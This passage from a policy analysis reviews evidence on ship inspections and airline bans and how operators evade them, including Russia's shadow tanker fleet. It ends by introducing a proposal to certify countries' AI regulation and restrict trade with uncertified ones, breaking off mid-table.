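The European system costs more to run, because someone has to assess every airline that wants to fly there and keep reviewing it. A ban on existing flights also gives the other government a stronger reason to retaliate, which FAA officials worried about in 1992. So far, the EU's list has rarely stopped existing flights. Indonesia's airlines had no European routes in 2007, and Air Express Algeria had no authorisation to fly. PIA did lose regular services, but because a technical agency suspended that one airline, which is easier for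 a government to accept than a public ban on all of its airlines.

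## What the evidence shows about safety

Access conditions can bring three kinds of improvement. Owners may repair the faults that inspectors record, so that a ship's next report is cleaner. Governments may improve their regulators. Finally, fewer ships may sink and fewer aircraft may crash, which is the purpose of the system but by far the hardest improvement to measure. Researchers have produced nearly twenty years of statistical studies on ship inspections and accidents, but in aviation they have mostly studied what bans and downgrades cost.

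### Why inspected ships have more accidents

*Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents* (2018) covers the world's merchant fleet from January 2010 to June 2015, with one observation per ship per year. In 34 percent of the 376,508 observations, inspectors from one of five port state control regimes had boarded the ship during the previous year. The study compares the yearly accident rates of these ships with those of the rest.

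| Accident within a year | Inspected ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| Very serious, including total loss | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| Serious or worse | 3.74% | 1.63% |
| Any accident | 7.96% | 3.01% |

Taken literally, the last row would mean that an inspection more than doubles a ship's risk of an accident. The study's explanation is that inspectors succeed in picking out risky ships. Exposure probably matters too, because a ship that calls at many ports is inspected more often and also has more chances to hit a quay.

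Inspectors tend to pick riskier ships, and every study of inspections has to deal with this selection problem. The simplest method is to control for risk factors such as a ship's age, type and flag. But inspectors also act on signs of risk that databases record poorly, such as a pilot's warning or a rusty hull. If the controls miss some of that risk, inspections will look less useful than they are.

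### Accidents after an inspection

In *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2007) combined 183,819 inspections over six years with three sets of accident records. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an accident when the others stay the same. They found that inspections reduced very serious casualties, which involve the loss of the ship, a death or severe pollution, but did not find an effect on serious or less serious ones.

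*The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (Knapp, 2006), the doctoral thesis behind the article, uses inspection records for 1999–2004 from six regimes: the Paris MoU, the US Coast Guard, Australia, and the Indian Ocean, South American and Caribbean agreements. The average estimated risk of a very serious casualty was 0.4 percent a year for ships these regimes had inspected and 0.9 percent for other ships. For serious casualties, the risk was higher for inspected ships, at 2.1 percent compared with 0.9 percent.

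Knapp concludes that each inspection lowers the probability of a very serious casualty by about 5 percent, depending on the ship, but the worked example in the thesis shows a much larger effect. A 15-year-old general cargo ship under the flag of Belize has an estimated 72 percent chance of a very serious casualty within six years with no inspections, 48 percent with one and 15 percent with six. The coefficients imply that each Paris MoU inspection lowers the odds by 42 percent, and each Indian Ocean inspection by 89 percent.

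It is hard to believe that one inspection has that large an effect. Part of the effect may arise because the model counts inspections over the whole six years, regardless of when the accident happened. A ship that sinks in the second year can't be inspected again, so lost ships will tend to have few inspections even if inspections do nothing. A ship that has only broken down returns to service and is inspected again. This distortion would therefore be strongest for very serious casualties and weak for the rest, which is the pattern Knapp and Franses found. Knapp's explanation is that human error plays a larger part in the less serious accidents and is harder to inspect for.

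The thesis acknowledges that its comparison group is also a problem. The Tokyo MoU didn't share its data, so ships inspected only by its members count as uninspected. Many of these ships sail in the South China Sea, where an unusually large share of accidents are very serious.

Australia's results are more convincing. Each Australian inspection was associated with about 16 percent lower odds of a serious casualty and 15 percent lower odds of a less serious one, where early sinkings should distort the count least. Reductions of that size are plausible, but ships that trade with Australia may still be better run in ways the model doesn't account for.

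A second study, *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008), covered only inspected ships. It matched ships that had an accident with accident-free "twins" of similar type, age or country of construction, and corrected for flag, changes of owner and other influences. It also checked whether a ship had been inspected in the six months before its accident, which deals with much of the timing problem.

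Detention mostly made no significant difference to the risk of an accident, and neither did the time between inspections. Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination, since a ship that several regions inspect in quick succession gains little from the last inspection. They also recommend reviewing how authorities release detained ships. However, the result for detention is ambiguous because a detained ship started in worse condition than the similar ship it was compared with. If repairs brought it up to the same level, there would be no difference in risk even though detention had made the ship safer.

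The twin design can't show what would happen without inspections, because every ship in it had at least one. The two studies also give different results on where inspections work best. In the thesis's main model, American inspections were among the most effective and South American ones among the least. In the 2008 article, the effect was stronger in South America than in North America. Because the ranking changes this much with the method, it is not a good basis for copying one region's practice.

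### What an inspection saves

In a later study, *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) used data on more than half a million ship arrivals and the insured values of hull and machinery, cargo, and third-party and pollution liability. They estimated that, by reducing accidents, an inspection saves $70,000 to $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship.

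The median saving is much lower, at $20,000 to $45,000. Most inspections therefore save fairly little, while a minority, mainly of older and larger ships, save a great deal. This is a good reason to select ships for inspection based on risk.

In *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*, Knapp (2020) estimated that inspections each year prevent accident costs equal to 25 to 40 percent of the total value at risk worldwide. Knapp also estimated that these savings fell by 6 to 11 percent in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors ashore. Both figures depend on an estimate of how inspections affect accidents, so they can be no more certain than that estimate.

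### Fewer faults at the next inspection

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied 4,080 Swedish inspection records, including 874 repeat inspections. They found that the number of deficiencies reported was 63 percent lower at a ship's next inspection.

Comparing each ship with itself removes much of the selection problem, because a ship's type and year of construction don't change between visits. Using one country's records also makes it less likely that the improvement came from a more lenient authority. But inspectors often board a ship when it is at its worst, and some ships would have improved by the next visit anyway. The repeat inspections also leave out ships that never came back, and an owner who doesn't intend to repair a ship has a reason to avoid the port where inspectors found its defects.

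So the 63 percent probably overstates what inspectors achieve, but it is large enough to show that many owners do what inspectors tell them. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) extended this work to 42,000 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2009 and followed how the types of deficiency changed between visits.

### Do deficiencies predict accidents?

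Inspection reports with fewer deficiencies matter only if those deficiencies are related to accidents. The 2018 study tested this by combining eight groups of deficiencies into a single index. Ships with above-average scores were about six times as likely to become a total loss in the following year as ships with below-average scores. They were also twice as likely to have a very serious accident, 1.5 times as likely to have a serious one and 1.3 times as likely to have a less serious one.

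Some of the index's link to accidents only reflects what a ship's age or type would already suggest. When the study added other risk factors, including flag, owner, and past detentions and accidents, the effect of the index on total losses and very serious accidents fell by about half. The remaining effect comes from what inspectors learned by going aboard. Deficiencies in crew qualifications, fatigue management, and living and working conditions made up only about 15 percent of all deficiencies, but they predicted accidents almost as well as the full set.

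According to the study, these results can also measure the benefit of repairs. In its example, a ship has one deficiency in each of the eight groups, and the next inspection finds none. The predicted yearly risk of a serious or worse accident falls from 6.2 to 3.2 percent. This drop would measure the benefit of the repairs only if the faults caused the extra risk. More likely, many of the faults are symptoms of a careless company, and replacing an expired flare removes a deficiency from the next report without making the company more careful.

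Insurers have found a similar link for detentions. According to TradeWinds, the Nordic Association of Marine Insurers reported in 2018 that ships under 10,000 gross tons were seven to nine times as likely to become a total loss if an authority had detained them in the previous three years. Insurers can use that figure without knowing whether detention makes ships safer, but a government needs to know that if it wants to use the figure to justify detaining them.

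### Serious accidents on ships that nobody inspected

*Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) uses data that include 790,000 inspections and 50,000 incidents involving ships worldwide. Of the ships that had a serious or very serious incident in 2020 or 2021, over 70 percent had not been inspected (in the same year, according to TradeWinds), and authorities had detained only 2.5 percent.

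The 70 percent figure is not as bad as it sounds, because a high share of accidents would fall on uninspected ships even if inspectors chose ships at random. In the 2018 study's data, about two-thirds of yearly observations had no inspection in the previous year. Inspections were also less frequent than usual during the pandemic. If inspections prevented every accident on the ships inspected, the figure would be 100 percent. It measures how many risky ships inspectors miss and provides little information about what happens to the ships they board.

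There is still a good case for better targeting, because around half of all inspections worldwide find no deficiencies. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) concluded from data on over 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 that authorities could improve safety considerably by considering accident risk more directly. Knapp told TradeWinds that authorities put too much weight on flags and past detentions, and that flags are "not really important in predicting future risks". A follow-up study suggested that better models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

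This finding and the Nordic insurers' can both be right. A detention is a strong warning sign, but few ships have one, and 97.5 percent of the ships in serious incidents had none.

The finding about flags is a bigger problem for the Paris MoU, whose risk score includes points for a poor flag. Those points also make a bad registry less attractive to shipowners, which gives the registry a reason to improve, so the case for removing them is weaker than it would be if the score were only meant to predict accidents. No study has measured how much this pressure improves safety. Until one does, reducing the flag's weight in the score seems better than removing it.

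### The same ship in a stricter port

Inspection results also depend on the inspector. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) analysed 32,206 inspections that 25 EU and EFTA countries carried out in 2014 and 2015. By then, the EU had made a common procedure binding on its members. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 53.5 percent of the inspections and detained the ship in 3.4 percent.

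Some countries receive older or worse ships than others, so the study controlled for the ships' characteristics. Countries still differed significantly in how often their inspectors found a deficiency and how often they detained a ship. The dataset identified individual inspectors, so Graziano and colleagues had to keep the countries anonymous.

The number of inspectors on the team was related to the number of deficiencies and detentions. Two inspectors may notice more than one, but authorities may also send a larger team when they expect trouble, which is the selection problem again. Inspectors' professional backgrounds made some difference to the types of deficiency they found, though less consistently. Knapp's thesis had found something similar across regions. For some deficiencies, the probability of detention differed by up to 4 percentage points between inspectors trained as deck officers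 and those trained as engineers.

Common rules therefore haven't produced consistent enforcement, even among countries with the same law, forms and database. Owners can exploit this by choosing lenient ports. The inconsistency is also unfair to flag states, because a registry whose ships mostly call at strict ports will have more detentions than one whose equally good ships call elsewhere. The Paris MoU's grading formula adjusts for chance but not for differences in how strict inspectors are. *Contribution of PSC authorities to ship accident prevention* (2021) proposes a partial remedy, a risk score that weights each deficiency by how rigorous the recording authority is.

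Uneven strictness makes trends over time hard to interpret, just as it does comparisons between regions. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that detentions across the main regimes have risen by about 70 percent in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat. The count alone can't show whether ships got worse or inspectors got stricter.

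### A better test of inspections

The recent studies are better at predicting accidents than at showing what prevents them. *Exploration of machine learning methods for maritime risk predictions* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) compared 144 versions of machine-learning models on 1.2 million observations. An authority could use such a model to decide which ship to board, but not to find out whether boarding it will help. *Effectiveness of port state control inspection using Bayesian network modelling* (Fan, Zheng and Luo, 2022) studied the effect of inspections on accidents and on the next inspection. Its model maps how the variables depend on one another, but the data still come from ships that inspectors chose.

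No study seems to have examined cases where something unrelated to a ship's condition changed how often inspectors boarded it. When the Paris MoU's new risk points take effect in July 2027, some ships will move immediately from high to standard risk, and inspectors may then board them half as often. Researchers could compare these ships' later accidents and deficiencies with those of similar ships whose risk class stayed the same. Very serious accidents are rare, so the first useful results would probably concern deficiencies and minor accidents. Researchers could make a similar comparison now using the pandemic, which stopped many inspections for reasons unrelated to the ships.

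### Airlines: costs and reforms, but little about crashes

No published study appears to have tested whether accidents became less frequent in countries that the FAA downgraded or the EU banned, compared with similar countries that faced neither measure. The existing statistical studies cover financial effects and air traffic.

Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared passenger numbers from 1994 to 2018 in six countries that the FAA had downgraded, including Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand, with those in 12 others. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in the downgraded ones over the same period. They then applied the result to Malaysia, which the FAA downgraded in November 2019, and estimated a loss of 722.5 million ringgit in GDP. The method assumes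 that traffic in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the downgrades. That is doubtful for a country like Indonesia, where fatal crashes shortly before the downgrade could have frightened passengers away on their own.

Sarmidi and colleagues also describe a 2015 study of the Philippines by Manuela and Vera. The FAA's downgrade had little effect on the country's aviation, but the EU ban that followed significantly reduced tourist arrivals, spending and length of stay. This is consistent with a ban having a stronger effect than a freeze on new routes. It also suggests why a government might respond to a ban even when its airlines rarely fly to Europe, because hotels and tour operators lose money too.

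The evidence that the European Commission's list of banned airlines leads to better regulators consists mostly of individual country cases and the Commission's own opinion of the list. An early Commission report called it "an efficient dissuasive measure", according to AeroSafety World (2010). The Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) described it as a strong incentive for other countries to improve. Benin and Mozambique fit this view. When the Commission lifted its bans on all airlines from both countries in 2017, the transport commissioner said their reforms had paid off, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *EC Removes Carriers from Benin and Mozambique from Blacklist* (2017).

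Such cases are weaker evidence that bans cause reform than they seem, because a country normally has to reform before it can leave the list. Every country that leaves will look like a success, whether it reformed because of the ban or for its own reasons. A better test would compare all banned countries, including those that stay banned for many years, with countries whose regulators were just as weak but which never faced a ban.

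Simply comparing the number of crashes before and after a government acts would mislead, because governments often act just after a disaster, and a year with a major crash is usually followed by years without one, whatever regulators do. For example, the FAA downgraded Pakistan's safety rating within two months of the Karachi crash, although Flight Safety Foundation noted that the agency gave no reason at the time.

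Crashes are also too rare for researchers to learn much about a ban's effect from one country's record. Suppose a country has a fatal crash every five years on average, and a ban halves that rate. Over the next ten years, the expected number falls from two to one. But even if the ban had no effect, there would be a 41 percent chance of one crash or none. Researchers would have to pool data from many countries over decades and allow for worldwide changes in aircraft and training.

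ICAO's audits are a quicker measure, because they produce results even for countries that have had no crash. Comparing the scores of banned or downgraded countries with those of equally weak countries that were neither would at least show whether access conditions improve regulators. The comparison would need to continue for several years after countries regained access, to catch relapses like Mexico's.

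## How operators avoid the checks

Owners who don't want to pay for repairs can choose ports where inspectors are lenient, or move a ship to another registry or classification society. A few ships leave detention without permission, and several hundred sail under flags they have no right to fly. The most complete way to avoid inspection is to keep a ship out of a region's ports while still sailing along its coasts, as tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil do in Europe.

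### Easier ports

Some European inspectors are stricter than others, which gives owners a reason to choose their ports carefully, but they may gain little by it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, analysed 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2006. Among the factors that explained detentions, the ship's age contributed 40 percent, its recognised organisation 31 percent and the place of inspection 17 percent. Detention rates differed between authorities mostly because different kinds of ships called at their ports. A bad ship sent to a port with few detentions could therefore still be detained. Cargo also limits the choice of port, since a ship carrying grain for Antwerp can't easily unload it in another region.

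### A new flag or classification society

Operators can gain more by changing flag. If the bulk carrier in the earlier example swapped a flag from the worst band for a White List flag, inspectors would have to board it only half as often. Its own detentions would stay on its record, though, because a ship keeps the same IMO number for life.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested whether owners behave this way, using six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. Their bivariate probit model jointly estimates whether a ship changed flag and whether it changed classification society. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to do both, and so were ships that had done so before.

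This fits with owners escaping inspection, but there are other explanations. Bad ships may change hands more often, and a classification society may drop a ship that its owner neglects. The repeat changes are more suspicious because they suggest some owners do this habitually. The Paris MoU's risk score has no points for a recent change of flag, and this result is a reason to consider adding them.

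Sanctioned tankers change flags much faster. Brunila (2026), in *Flags of Deceit*, studied 797 ships that Western governments had sanctioned for their part in Russia's oil trade and found that the median ship had flown three earlier flags. That number alone proves little, because the ships are about 21 years old on average and many will have been sold several times, but the direction of the changes is more informative. Dividing each ship among its past and current flags, Brunila found that Malta lost about 50 ships and gained one, and the Marshall Islands lost 70 and gained 4. Sierra Leone gained 62 and lost 5, and Cameroon gained 52 and lost 3.

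Malta and the Marshall Islands are on the Paris MoU's White List, and Cameroon has the worst record on the Black List. Owners trying to reduce inspections in Europe would move their ships from Cameroon's flag to one of the other two. Moving a ship from Malta's or the Marshall Islands' flag to Cameroon's makes sense only if European ports no longer matter to the owner.

Some of these owners change almost every detail by which an authority might recognise a ship. *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers*, an analysis by the maritime data company Windward, followed 38 tankers that Cameroon expelled from its registry in May 2026. In three years, the tankers had changed flag 117 times and used 58 names and 94 management companies. Changing managers could also weaken the Paris MoU's company ratings, because a new company has no record of its own.

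### Leaving detention without permission

Detained ships rarely leave port without permission, and the Paris MoU bans far fewer ships for this than for failing to arrive at an agreed repair yard. An owner can get much the same result by obtaining permission to sail to a yard and then going elsewhere. Either way, the ship loses access to the whole region, so these tactics suit only owners who can find work for the ship somewhere else.

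### False flags and forged certificates

A ship flies a false flag when it claims a nationality that the country never granted or has withdrawn. The IMO says in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026) that fraudsters build convincing registry websites, issue forged certificates and pose as a country's maritime administration. Some of the affected countries have no international registry. Almost 40 IMO members have reported that ships used their flags without consent.

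The tanker *Midag* shows how an owner can combine these methods. According to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026), the ship was called *Midas* and flew Panama's flag when it loaded at a Russian Pacific port in May 2026. The United States sanctioned it later that month for carrying Iranian oil. It took the name *Midag* in July, and since then a commercial ship database has listed it as falsely claiming the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe.

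Other operators give their ships the identities of scrapped vessels. In December 2026 Norwegian shipowners asked the IMO to act against tankers with such false identities, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels*.

Crews can also falsify a ship's position. Ships broadcast their identity and location through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and switching it off makes insurers and port officials suspicious. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) estimates that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships have probably broadcast false positions instead. The range is wide because jamming by others can also produce false coordinates. False positions don't fool officials in the port, who can see the ship, but they mislead distant regulators and cargo trackers about where the ship loaded its cargo.

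False papers matter for safety as well as for sanctions. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, notes in *Flags of inconvenience* that a false flag voids a ship's insurance, so coastal taxpayers may have to pay for a spill. CREA found that 113 falsely flagged ships, which no flag state was supervising, carried 11 million tonnes of Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025.

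### The tankers that pass Europe's ports

The largest group of ships outside the inspection system carries Russian oil. In December 2022 the European Union banned seaborne imports of Russian crude, and the G7 countries let their companies ship and insure it for other buyers only if it sold below a price cap, initially 60 dollars a barrel. Sellers who wanted more than the cap needed ships and insurers from elsewhere. According to New Strategy Center's *The Shape of Putins Shadows* (2026), the resulting "shadow fleet" grew from just over 100 ships at the start of 2022 to more than 400 by mid-2023.

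Later estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary with which ships analysts count. Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands* puts it at 977 tankers over 34,000 deadweight tons, or 17.3 percent of the world's tankers of that size. Brunila cites a broader estimate of up to 1,942 ships, 882 of them under sanctions. Both totals include ships in the Iranian and Venezuelan trades. The ships in the Freight News estimate are 20 years old on average, compared with 15 for the mainstream fleet.

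Windward's figures for mid-2026 show where the sanctioned tankers are registered. The last two columns give the Paris MoU's record for all ships under the same flag.

| Flag | Sanctioned tankers | Paris MoU inspections, 2023–2025 | Paris MoU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | over 200 | 83 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 157, at least 20 of them falsely | 138 | Black |
| Sierra Leone | 98 | 172 | Grey |
| Equatorial Guinea | 38 | fewer than 30 | none |

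The grades are a poor guide to these tankers, because inspectors in Europe rarely see them. Sierra Leone's 98 sanctioned tankers don't hurt its chances of reaching the White List as long as they stay out of European ports.

In its report for 2025, the Paris MoU warned that ships operating "outside legitimate oversight" may be substandard and may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them beyond its regular inspections.

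### Why the port state's power doesn't reach them

Inspectors in Antwerp can detain a ship because its owner chose to send it there. A tanker sailing from a Russian Baltic port to India passes through the Danish straits but does not need to enter a Danish port, so Denmark cannot enforce safety rules by refusing it entry.

A tanker passing through Denmark's territorial sea has the right of innocent passage, and farther out it is subject almost only to its flag state's jurisdiction. Coastal states may intervene over actual pollution, but a rusty hull or doubtful insurance doesn't by itself end the right to pass.

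Ships without a nationality are the main exception. Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel is stateless. A falsely flagged ship is stateless. It also loses the protection of innocent passage, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. An owner who forges a ship's papers therefore escapes supervision by a flag state but gives foreign navies a reason to board.

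### What coastal states tried in 2025 and 2026

The mildest measure was to ask passing tankers for proof of insurance against oil spills, which Germany and Sweden began doing in July 2025. An unsatisfactory answer doesn't give them a clear right to stop the ship, but it can help governments decide which ships to sanction. Inspectors can check insurance certificates properly only in port. The Tokyo MoU's members agreed in October 2025 to run an inspection campaign on these certificates, as the Paris MoU had already done.

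Britain and the EU have also sanctioned more than 650 individual ships since the end of 2023, according to Windward. Sanctions cut a ship off from ports and services in those countries and make registries wary. The think tank CREA studied 72 sanctioned ships that later joined the Russian registry. After being sanctioned, they changed flags every three to four months, about three times as often as before, according to The Maritime Executive.

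At the same time, diplomats pressed registries to expel the ships. RUSI considers this some of the most effective work so far, and reports that Panama and other cooperative registries have removed hundreds of ships. But expulsion doesn't stop a ship from sailing. Of the 38 tankers that Cameroon expelled in May, 24 kept broadcasting Cameroon's flag. Five moved to Sierra Leone's flag, four to Equatorial Guinea's and two to Russia's.

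It isn't always clear whether a new flag is real. PISM, a Polish research institute, treats Equatorial Guinea's flag as legitimate but weak in *The results and limits of European states' interventions against the Russian shadow fleet* (2026). But Windward couldn't identify who runs the registry, and a Turkish company that had advertised itself as the registry's agent said its contract had been suspended.

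Boardings have had the most visible effect. European countries boarded and detained about 13 tankers in their coastal waters in the first half of 2026. British marines seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on 14 June (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). EU naval missions also began boarding tankers to verify their flags, and had done so six times by the end of August (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026).

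Navies often let the ship sail on after these boardings. EU personnel boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November, found that its flag was false and let it continue. On 1 December the crew of a Spanish frigate did the same with the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a navy to check a ship's nationality but doesn't automatically allow it to seize the ship for breaching sanctions. The mission said its findings could support further sanctions or action by the port state at the ship's destination.

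### Fewer false flags, more Russian ones

The number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's fleet fell from a peak of 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to CREA. PISM, also using CREA data, reports a fall from 138 to 48 over the year to July. The starting figures differ, but both sources show a drop of more than half. PISM also reports that in July, for the first time, no ship without a valid flag loaded oil at the Baltic ports.

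Worldwide, however, the number of falsely flagged ships listed by the IMO rose from 470 at the end of 2025 to 587 by late November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) and Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Iranian oil probably explains much of the difference. Windward estimates that 62 percent of the roughly 430 tankers in that trade, or about 270 ships, fly false flags. Those tankers have less reason to pass the European coasts where navies were boarding tankers.

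Many ships in the Russian fleet switched from false flags to the Russian flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Russia registered 107 more ships, 93 of them already under sanctions, and its fleet grew from 280 to 382. The *Boracay* switched after French forces intercepted it in September 2025. It was out of service for two months and reappeared in January as the *Phoenix*, under the Russian flag. Boarding such a ship again would be much riskier, because Russia has sent warships and aircraft to escort tankers and has threatened to retaliate against countries that detain its ships.

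Russia doesn't seem eager to register the whole fleet. New registrations fell from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. The Maritime Executive attributes the slowdown mainly to a draft decree that would cap the age of ships the registry accepts. RUSI suggests that Russia also fears liability for a disaster and wants to look like a respectable maritime power at the IMO. If so, Russia still responds to the pressure that flag states are supposed to feel.

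A valid flag improves safety only modestly. It gives a coastal state a government to complain to, but it does not make an old tanker any sounder. The gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz*, which had joined the Russian registry, exploded in the Mediterranean in March 2026 with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas aboard. Russia did not mount a salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

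### When a large country leaves the system

The Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership from 20 May 2022, three months after the invasion of Ukraine. Until then, a tanker loading at one of Russia's Baltic or Arctic ports was calling at a member's port. Russia shared its inspection results with the other members and was supposed to turn away any ship that one of them had banned. A tanker can now load in Russia and sail the length of Europe without calling at any active member's port.

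The loss of information may matter more than the loss of the inspections themselves, since Russian inspectors would have had little freedom to detain tankers that their government depends on. According to the Tokyo MoU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, Russia is still a full member of the Tokyo MoU, and the region's inspection database is in Moscow under the Russian transport ministry. The link between this database and the Paris MoU's is "temporarily suspended", although the Tokyo MoU still sends its results to the IMO and to Equasis, a public ship database. Asian authorities thus depend on Russia for a system that helps them decide which ships to inspect, and their committee has had a group working on a backup.

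Russia's membership in the Tokyo MoU, the port state control agreement for the Asia-Pacific, also shows the limits of keeping a country in such an agreement. The *Midas* loaded at Kozmino, a Russian port in the MoU's region, and membership gives Russia no stronger motive to detain tankers there. China, a major buyer of the oil, is also a member. Its inspectors could examine the tankers when they unload, and they have far more leverage over them than Denmark does. Port state control could still reach much of the fleet, but only if governments that want the oil enforce it.

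### Leased aircraft and partner airlines

An airline can't hide a scheduled service, since it files flight plans, talks to air traffic controllers and advertises its timetable. A false nationality would be of little use, because the airline needs permission before its first flight.

Airlines use lawful substitutes instead, such as wet leases, in which they hire an aircraft with its crew. Both the American and European rules allow this. A dry lease, of the aircraft alone, wouldn't help, because the restricted airline would still operate the flight under its own authority's supervision. A wet lease puts the flight under a better regulator, the opposite of what happens when a tanker is reflagged to Cameroon. The airline keeps its customers, and the passengers get the protection the rule was meant to provide. But leasing costs more than using its own aircraft, so the airline still has a reason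 to seek readmission.

Routing a banned airline's passengers through a partner protects them less. The banned airline can fly them to a hub outside Europe, where they change to an approved airline, so European regulators protect them only on the second flight. This also weakens the ban, because the banned airline still earns money from people travelling to Europe.

### Improvement or a separate market

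Exclusion is most likely to improve behaviour when the operator badly wants to return and can meet the conditions at a reasonable cost. Garuda could not replace the European passengers who wanted to fly with it to Amsterdam, and most shipowners would lose too much business if they were banned from every port from Norway to Greece. In both cases, the operator knows what it has to fix. A sanctioned tanker's owner has much less to gain from repairs, because the ship is on the list for what it carries and fixing its safety defects won't get it removed.

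The excluded group also needs to be too small to support its own services. The Paris MoU bans so few ships that nobody would set up an insurer or a classification society for them. But the fleet of about a thousand tankers that carries nearly 70 percent of Russia's seaborne crude is large enough to support both. Russian state insurers now cover many of these ships, and the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping classes 26 of Equatorial Guinea's 38 ships. Western owners have also helped by selling old tankers into the fleet at prices far above scrap value, earning more than 6 billion dollars, according to an investigation that Freight News cites.

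Once such a market exists, further exclusion achieves less. RUSI points out that a Russian-flagged tanker is unlikely to seek insurance, finance or certificates from G7 countries, so a ban on those services would hardly affect it. The EU has considered a full ban on maritime services for Russian oil but postponed it, partly because Greece and Malta feared the business would move to other countries.

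Sanctions, rather than safety inspections, seem to have created this fleet. It grew after the price cap, and nothing suggests that ordinary detentions would ever drive a thousand tankers out of Europe's ports. But the sanctions weakened safety enforcement, because the ships that left were old ones that inspectors had most reason to board. A government that uses the same ports and services to enforce both safety and foreign policy may become less able to enforce safety rules when it pushes hard on foreign policy.

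RUSI reports, however, that the fleet serving this separate market cost about 14 billion dollars to build, and flag changes and detentions keep adding to the expense. RUSI proposes that Britain and the EU publish a list of high-risk registries, based partly on inspection results, for banks and insurers to use. Most banks don't currently look at the Paris or Tokyo grades. The list would put pressure on registries such as Sierra Leone's, which also serve owners who need Western finance, but it would have little effect on ships that already use Russian insurers and the Russian flag.

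## The proposal to certify countries for AI and restrict trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar access conditions for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose AI regulation meets an international standard, and certified countries would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification because the IAIO would judge a country's regulator instead of each AI company or model. The paper's twelve authors came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft.

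The plan covers civilian AI and leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence use. Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first because companies were producing most of the leading models and because arms control is slow and often fails. They concentrate on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety.

The proposal is modelled on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list or a black list. It monitors grey-listed countries more closely while they fix agreed problems. For countries on the black list, it asks other countries to apply extra checks to financial dealings and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

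### From a minimum standard to a trade ban

Governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard. Trager and colleagues don't expect agreement on privacy or other questions where societies' values differ, but they think governments share enough interest in public safety to agree on some rules for frontier AI. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the organisation first and then draw in others through their trade policies.

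The IAIO would then examine whether each country had put the standard into law and could reliably enforce it. The FATF already does something similar when it checks whether a country's rules achieve 11 defined outcomes in practice. A government with too few experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its AI companies directly, but would impose any penalties itself. This would help poor countries that might otherwise fail because they can't afford inspectors, a problem the FAA's programme has never fully solved.

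Certified countries would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The ban would extend to goods designed with AI, so a certified country would have to turn away a car whose designers had used a model trained in an uncertified country, if customs officers could detect this. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law would probably permit such a ban.

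Certified countries could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified ones. Existing export control groups, such as those for missile and nuclear technology, have a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member can't go to another. Trager and colleagues would copy this policy. They expect that countries would need a certificate to buy chips but could still be refused, since governments also restrict chips for other reasons. This weakens the offer to China in particular, because it might still not get the chips even if it built an exemplary regulator and opened it to foreign assessors.

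Each country's regulator would issue three kinds of licence. The thresholds below are Trager and colleagues' examples. FLOP are the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs during training.

| Licence | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
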